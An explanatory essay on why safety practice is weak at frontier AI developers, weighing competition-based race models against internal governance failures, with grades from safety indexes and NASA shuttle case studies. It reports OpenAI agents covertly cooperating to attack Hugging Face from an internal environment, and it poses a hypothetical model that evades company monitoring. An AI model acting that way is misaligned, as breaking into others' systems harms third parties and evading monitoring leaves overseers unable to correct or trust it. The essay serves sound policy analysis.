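# Why safety practice is weak at frontier AI developers: competition between companies and failures of internal governance

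## What weak safety practice means at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier has no official cutoff, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, covers nine companies in its twice-yearly report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The list extends slightly beyond the frontier. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies,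 and the institute wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

These companies make decisions that affect safety long before they release a product. During training, managers choose which abilities to develop and whether to continue if a model turns out to have a dangerous one. Once the model works, the company's own staff begin to use it, and the institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use becomes broad. Someone also has to decide how long testing lasts, how hard testers try to draw out hidden abilities, whether outsiders can test the model too, and who receives it. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for capability assessments, and opened it to the public on July 9, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Security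 matters at every stage, especially the protection of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy and run.

A model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, as Brundage and colleagues point out, though release gets most of the attention. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act over many steps on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face from a supposedly secure internal environment.

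Safety practice is what a developer does about such risks: testing, monitoring, security, reporting, and decisions to delay. It is weak when it is inadequate for the risk. Anyone who calls a company's practice weak is therefore also judging how large the risk is, and some of the disagreement about AI developers is about the size of the risk.

Safety culture, which is harder to see, is the set of shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats a safety concern that conflicts with other goals. The term comes from the nuclear industry. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, that give safety overriding priority, so that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted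 by their significance". Rules alone do not meet this definition, because people can know a rule, file the required paperwork, and still treat the hazard as someone else's responsibility.

Meta, for example, has a written whistleblowing policy that sets out how employees can report dangers and be protected. The Future of Life Institute rates the policy's quality as reasonable, but finds that Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars a person from criticising the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. An engineer deciding whether to report a problem would presumably give more weight to how Meta treated earlier critics than to the text of the policy.

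### Safety frameworks

A developer sets out its safety practice in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. The first frameworks date from 2023, and twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including Amazon, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most companies state when they will run evaluations, how they intend to oversee their own compliance, and how they will revise the policy.

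A good framework works as a chain of if-then commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal, which they take from older high-risk industries:

1. The company states its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept.
2. It picks a measurable sign of danger and sets a threshold for it.
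3. It pairs that threshold with a second one, for how well the safeguards must work once the model crosses the first.
4. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, the company pauses development or deployment until they can.

In a hypothetical case involving biological weapons, the sign of danger might be how much a model improves a novice's score on a laboratory planning exercise, and the matching requirement might be that filters stop nearly all dangerous requests from expert attackers. If the company wrote down both numbers in advance, an outsider could tell whether it had kept its word.

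Actual frameworks are much looser. Stelling and colleagues find that most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about significant steps such as a pause, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Some companies also tie their precautions to what rivals do. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six large American companies indicate that they weigh a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

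Frameworks began as voluntary documents and now have some legal backing. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as further state laws in force or soon to take effect.

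### How outsiders grade the developers

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from public material: companies' technical reports on their models, research papers, policies, benchmark results and press coverage. The institute also sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, using absolute standards and choosing their own weights. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

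| Developer | Overall (score) | Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F | D | F |
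| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | D- | F |

The last column, existential safety, grades readiness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company gets better than a D+ in it. The differences between companies are at least as striking as how low the best grades are. Anthropic and Mistral sell broadly similar products but are more than two full grades apart, so whatever weakens safety practice does not affect all companies equally.

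Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI rated only the twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic again came first, with 34%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. There the imaginary company scored 75%, and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

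The two ratings agree on who leads, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading.

### What the grades cannot show

Both ratings rest mainly on documents that the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also cannot see what a company spends on protecting its model weights. It warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, and that it has trouble distinguishing companies that do little safety work from those that disclose little of what they do.

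The five companies that answered the survey all rank above the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but participation is itself one of the 37 indicators, and a whole domain rewards disclosure, so part of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral reflects how much each company publishes. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Readers who disagree with that call will want to discount the grades a little further.

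Documents can also make a company's safety practice look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and acknowledge that written commitments may not match what a company does. Brundage and colleagues add that public accounts of safety tests rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The problem may be growing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, frontier companies are disclosing less, and independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

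As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose third-party audits, in which an independent body examines a developer's practice with access to non-public information, including governance records and staff interviews. Such audits may soon become routine in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Even auditors will find safety culture hard to measure. Older industries have used safety-culture questionnaires for decades, but researchers have checked few of them against accident records.

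### Whether practice is improving, or already good enough

Some evidence counts against the claim that safety practice is weak. Brundage and colleagues want much tougher scrutiny, but they write that many frontier developers "invest substantially in safety and security". The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and internal use. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since developers are being compared with aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to build their safety practices. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) finds more safety benchmarks and more organisations with responsible-use policies across the wider AI industry,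 though this growth is uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

The grades themselves do little to support this view. Of the eight companies that the institute also graded in winter 2025, one has since improved its grade, three have kept the same grade and four have dropped. Two new indicators on harms and military use may explain part of the decline. However, the institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger line. Those pledges were among the strongest promises in the written frameworks, which have otherwise become fuller.

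Worry about future models accounts for only a small part of the poor marks, which suggests that safety practice is inadequate even for the models that exist today. Leaving out the existential safety column would raise Anthropic's average by roughly a quarter of a grade point, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's by about a fifth, but all three would still be below a B. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the whole framing of existential risk from hypothetical future AI. Yet it draws on past industrial disasters to argue that the preconditions for disaster are widespread in the information technology sector: permanent rush work, weak internal controls, and cultures of "no bad news".

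The best argument that safety practice is adequate is that companies have held back models they judged dangerous. Anthropic did so in 2026 with Mythos, a system that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. This was a real precaution and probably a costly one. But adequacy became harder to defend in July, when agents already in use inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The institute had stopped collecting evidence a few weeks earlier, so its grades don't reflect the attack.

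People who think current safety practice is too weak disagree about the cause. Some blame competition between companies. They argue that each developer expects to fall behind its rivals if it spends more time on safety, so it cuts precautions it might prefer to keep. On this view, even a well-run company with conscientious leaders would end up with weak safety practice.

According to the governance explanation, safety practice is weak because warnings do not reach the people who make decisions, safety staff cannot stop a release, and boards do not restrain executives. These internal failures would do harm even if the company had no rivals.

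## The argument that competition between developers is the cause

The argument that blames competition for weak safety practice has four premises:

1. Being first pays far more than being second.
2. Precautions cost time.
3. No company can trust its rivals to take the same precautions.
4. Customers and investors do not punish risks that they cannot see.

If all four are true, a company does better by cutting precautions, whatever its rivals do. Every company then cuts them, and all end up with more risk than they wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many people in the industry think they are in one. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition citing "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

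### How well the premises hold up

The case for a large first-mover advantage comes from ordinary business economics. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that a leader can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. They also warn that the advantage may not be large, because latecomers can copy the leader's research, see which products sell, and wait until the rules are clearer. Some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the rewards of being first can cause premature releases, but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

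Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, help companies that are behind and make a lead less valuable, since a customer who waits a little may get something similar for less. But a company whose lead doesn't last has to keep renewing it. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that frontier companies need to outpace competitors partly to stop customers from moving to open-weight providers. The argument therefore doesn't require the race to have an end. Askell and colleagues also apply it to a perpetual race, as long as being ahead is worth a fair amount and no company's lead is secure.

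Competition explains short testing periods better than it explains the lack of internal audit. Long tests delay a release, and chips that run safety research cannot also train the next model. But naming an executive responsible for risk, or letting internal auditors see test results, takes almost nothing away from a training run, and SaferAI still found internal audit missing from most companies' frameworks. Competition might play some part in this, since a company could avoid auditors for fear that they would later find a reason for delay.

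Some safety work may help a company compete. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better tools against misalignment. This is a version of the "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety as they do on price. The argument is plausible for faults that users notice, because a model that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files is a worse product, but much less plausible for dangers that the buyer never sees or that fall on somebody else.

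Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces add to the pressure of liability law when a product harms its own customers, but do too little about catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a disaster big enough to bankrupt a developer costs its shareholders no more than one ten times as bad.

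Even when customers are the ones at risk, they can reward safety only if they can judge it. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this problem by giving each careless team some chance of being exposed. Buyers reject an exposed team's product, so the team earns nothing from the market. Careless development becomes unprofitable if exposure is likely enough, so the premise about hidden risk amounts to a claim that exposure is unlikely.

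Investors add to the pressure from competition. Mills reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to justify those valuations with better and better models. She also gives the opposing view that companies have to worry about civil or criminal liability if their products are unsafe.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same comparison and concludes that AI development lacks these stabilising mechanisms. If so, competition weakens safety practice when nothing outside the company sets a minimum standard, but is not a sufficient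 cause on its own.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking more precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winning team's *s* is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

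A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The rival has two options:

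- **Stay behind.** The leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, so the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Overtake.** The rival has to make up the gap by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − Δ.

The rival has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

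With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and disaster has probability 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.5. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it stays behind (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2). At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken. In all these cases the more capable team wins, and any danger comes from the safety it gives up to stay ahead. If the two teams are exactly level, the formula gives a safety level of zero for any enmity above zero.

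Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens with more teams and with different amounts of information. They draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. A wider range means that skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less. For a range of 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
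|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only their own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Adding teams increases the risk in this setting, mostly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability or because each team has a smaller chance of winning. Teams knowing more about where they stand also increases the risk, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

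Both patterns have exceptions in the model. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when every team knows everything than when each knows only its own capability. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The model's result depends mostly on a few assumptions. Giving up one unit of safety adds exactly one unit of speed, so a rival can wipe out a lead of 0.2 by giving up 0.2 of safety. If cutting safety added half as much speed, the leader in the worked example could double its safety level. The race also happens only once and has one winner, so there are no fast followers and teams can't respond to a rival's earlier moves. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad for a team as a disaster, so a team that is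 about to lose risks nothing by cutting safety.

The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker that knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so it leaves out the problems central to the governance explanation: warnings that don't reach decision-makers and safety staff who have no power. It therefore shows that competition could weaken safety practice even at a perfectly run company, but it isn't evidence that competition is the cause at real companies.

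### What later models change

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. The two players are states, though the same reasoning could apply to companies. Both gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can wait, deploy a version they understand fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build.

In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the player behind is still fairly capable, that player gambles on the riskier technology, and the danger falls once it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the player behind is hopelessly far back, that player holds back, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Only enmity has a consistent effect, since more of it either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

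Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both players always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither player ever deploys it. A modest safety improvement can therefore lead players to deploy a version they would otherwise have left unused.

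Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who had played a race game in pairs. Each round, a player could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe steps, which earned more money but carried a growing risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

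This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the size of the risk and attitudes to risk would affect players' choices, but the data did not support either prediction. They found the other patterns afterwards, in exploratory analysis. Every player also had a rival, and unsafe steps paid more in any case, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have taken them without a rival.

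Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for a company to go too fast. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. With three companies, each counts a third of the extra hazard from its own speed and ignores the rest.

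Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept the delay. For racing companies, the threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is how much they discount the future each month, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3%, of which 7.5 percentage points come from competition for the prize. If one rule set the pace for everyone, the industry would accept a month's delay that removed only 0.25%.

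The table applies this to a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation in Gan's model | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
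| Three companies, one common pace | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan then chose κ so that three racing companies would behave as they do in the scenario. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be to explain that behaviour, but does not test whether it is that strong. The split between the two causes also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, but making each company count all of its own hazard first lowers it to 33%, which leaves much less of the risk to attribute to the contest.

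Two of Gan's other results matter more for the argument. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If every company has to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies respond by putting more into capabilities too, and risk falls only to 53.6%. This response resembles the compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

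In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. In a large enough market, firms' incentives lead them to race towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them and they would be better off if nobody did.

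Competition does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and both hold back until safety knowledge catches up, even though they care only about profit. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

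In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to one another, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Information has a different effect in Armstrong's model, where teams choose once and use what they know mainly to decide when to gamble. Real developers release AI models repeatedly and use stronger ones internally first, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation.

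An emphasis on openness has limits. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In such races, a player that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

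### When companies can cooperate

Whether a developer should take precautions depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Askell and colleagues write this as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. A company does better by being careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the rival is careful, and *d* if both cut corners.

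Whether a company does better by being careful can depend on *c*, the payoff from cutting corners alone. In an invented example, *a* is 3, *b* is 0 and *d* is 1. If *c* is 4, being careful is worth 3*p* and cutting corners is worth 3*p* + 1, so cutting corners is better however much the company trusts its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 2, cutting corners is worth *p* + 1, so being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

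Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the others will probably be careful.
- **Shared upside:** companies gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone does not lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cutting corners while others are careful.
- **Shared downside:** companies do badly if everyone cuts corners.

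Trust alone is enough for companies to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as fines, liability or customers who pay less for unsafe products. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cuts corners may face retaliation later. Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on price or performance. But outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer is keeping its side of an agreement, and the leading AI developers are nearly level, which raises the reward for cheating.

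It is hard to say which game the frontier developers are playing. To find out, one would have to see whether a company kept up its precautions once it was confident that its rivals had done the same. Support for a joint slowdown doesn't settle the question, because players in both games would rather all hold back than all race.

Askell and colleagues also admit that a company can cut corners unintentionally, because it fails to foresee the consequences of low spending on safety. They mention poor corporate governance as another source of bad decisions about risk. Having a more trustworthy rival would not fix either problem.

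### The United States and China

Competition between countries adds to the competition between companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulation games in which races developed between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. In most of the games, states competed through their companies, which then ignored or played down safety. Because the participants were playing roles, the games illustrate how competition can weaken safety but do not measure how often it does.

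Competition between countries makes it harder for regulation to limit the effects of competition between companies. A government can set a minimum safety standard for all the companies on its territory, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this is much harder beyond its borders. A government that fears losing the race may also decide against setting a standard at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the argument for that decision "Regulation Sacrifice", and criticises its assumption that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure.

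Two rival states also need not be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can follow. If catastrophe seems bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it seems minor compared with losing the race, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In the third situation, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

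Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited now but growing as governments and the public take the danger more seriously. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Most of the paper's evidence about how people perceive the danger comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what a president or a general secretary believes.

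If beliefs matter this much, talk of a race can help create one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warn that the race narrative carries risks in addition to those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater danger of conflict. They also acknowledge that some of the competition is real. Research groups compete for scarce talent, and China has announced that it wants to lead the world in AI.

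Two of the earlier examples show how talk of a race could do harm. In the stag hunt, a company that comes to think its rival is more likely than not to cut corners will cut them too, even though no payoff has changed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rhetoric that pushed enmity from 0.4 to 1 would raise the probability of disaster from 0.5 to 0.8. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the company would cut corners however much it trusted its rival. So the objection by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh is strongest if cooperation was already possible.

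Some of this talk comes from AI companies themselves. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a later paper co-written by ÓhÉigeartaigh, reports that the industry's biggest companies promote the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. The race may be real even if companies exaggerate it, but when they use it to argue against shared safety rules, they help preserve the competitive pressure that they give as their reason for not slowing down.

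## The argument that the companies' own governance is the cause

Suppose a developer is so far ahead that it could hold back its next model for three months without losing a customer. A tester discovers that the model sometimes evades the company's monitoring, and thinks three months would be enough to fix it. According to the governance explanation, the company may well still release the model on schedule. The tester can write a report but has no say over the date. The executive who sets the date owns a lot of shares and has promised investors growth, and anyone who could object depends on that executive for their job. The company therefore accepts a known risk, even though no rival forced it to.

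The argument depends on all three conditions in this example: the people who see the risk do not make the decision, the people who make it gain from speed or growth, and nobody with the power to stop them is independent of them. If an independent committee could halt the release, for instance, the executive's shares would matter much less.

A company that gains from speed also loses from an accident. If the person who decides has a bigger share of the gain than of the loss, that person can do better by releasing on time even when the company would do better to wait. Let *p* be the probability that releasing on time causes an accident. A manager who gets a bonus *b* for meeting the date, and would personally lose *m* in an accident, does better by releasing if *b* > *pm*. The company does better only if *g* > *pc*, where *g* is its gain from releasing on time and *c* is its loss from an accident.

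In a hypothetical case, a release has a 5% chance of causing an accident. The manager who decides whether to release would receive a $1 million bonus for doing so and lose $10 million in an accident, for an average gain of $0.5 million. The company would gain $20 million from the release and lose $2 billion in an accident, for an average loss of $80 million. Competition could increase both the bonus and the company's gain, but this conflict of interest can exist without a rival. The company could fix the problem by changing the bonus or letting someone else decide.

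This fits hired managers better than founders, who often have most of their wealth in the company and would lose a great deal. With founders, the greater danger is that they underestimate *p* and nobody can correct them. The example also leaves out a company that understands a risk and takes it because strangers would bear the harm. Such a company may be well governed from its shareholders' point of view, and the limits of liability explain its behaviour better than poor governance does. The distinction is less clear at OpenAI and Anthropic because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

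### Four kinds of governance failure

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions, drawn from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, that anyone controlling a hazardous process must meet. The controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, the ability to change what the process does, feedback about its current state, and an accurate model of how it behaves.

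Dobbe's four conditions are about AI systems and the institutions around them, but they also apply to a company's management. In a badly governed company, no single person or body meets all four. Safety staff may understand the model and have the test results but be unable to delay a release. The chief executive can delay it but sees only a short summary of the tests. The board's stated purpose may include safety, but it may still learn about a problem only after the launch.

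**Information does not reach senior management.** This can happen without a cover-up, because each layer of management shortens the report it passes on and caveats are easy to cut. Knowledge may also be scattered, so that one team knows a model is good at hacking and another knows the test environment has a weak point. Kroll and colleagues list concealment and fragmentation of risk among the reasons organisations systematically underestimate it. They also describe companies that manage risk as an end in itself, so that the paperwork is complete but no longer reduces risk.

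**Safety staff lack power.** Even when they report a danger clearly, executives may still release the product on schedule. When Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, quit in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME reported. Safety staff need not win every argument. Someone has to weigh the benefits of a delay against its drawbacks, and a team that is held responsible only for accidents has little reason to approve a release. But the team's advice is easy to ignore if an executive can overrule it without having to give reasons or get a second opinion.

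**Boards cannot or will not act.** Most boards meet only occasionally and depend on management for information, so they may be unable to judge a technical warning in time. Others could act but have reasons not to. A board that does act can also see its decision reversed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and he was back within days.

A shareholder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who insist on caution. The same power lets a cautious founder ignore investors who want speed, so concentrated ownership is a failure only when the owner is wrong and nobody else in the company can do anything about it.

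### NASA: failure without a market rival

NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts to dangers that people inside the programme had already raised. The first shuttle, Challenger, broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had lost their flexibility in the cold.

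The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation on a conference call. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The next morning it was 36°F (2°C) at the launch pad.

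The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' recommendation. No safety representative took part in the call. At Marshall, safety staff reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Two of the four failures, blocked information and powerless safety staff, therefore occurred on the same evening.

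The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced the decision to launch Challenger back several years. Engineers first found O-ring damage in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When later flights showed more damage, the engineers judged it partly against what they had already accepted. Each time, they accepted slightly more damage and had an analysis to support doing so. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

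Her account challenges a simple version of the governance argument. In her view, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable, because years of pressure to keep flying had shaped what seemed normal to them. She did not find that they knew the launch was unsafe and gambled on it. If she is right, giving an independent person the power to stop a launch may not be enough, since a reviewer who judges this year's damage against what was accepted last year could well approve it too. An AI developer could drift in the same way if it compares each model's misbehaviour only with the previous model's, and not with a limit fixed in advance.

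The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, 2003. Two weeks earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam onto the shuttle, but it had done so since the first flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the missions for which it had pictures. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, NASA kept flying while it looked into the cause.

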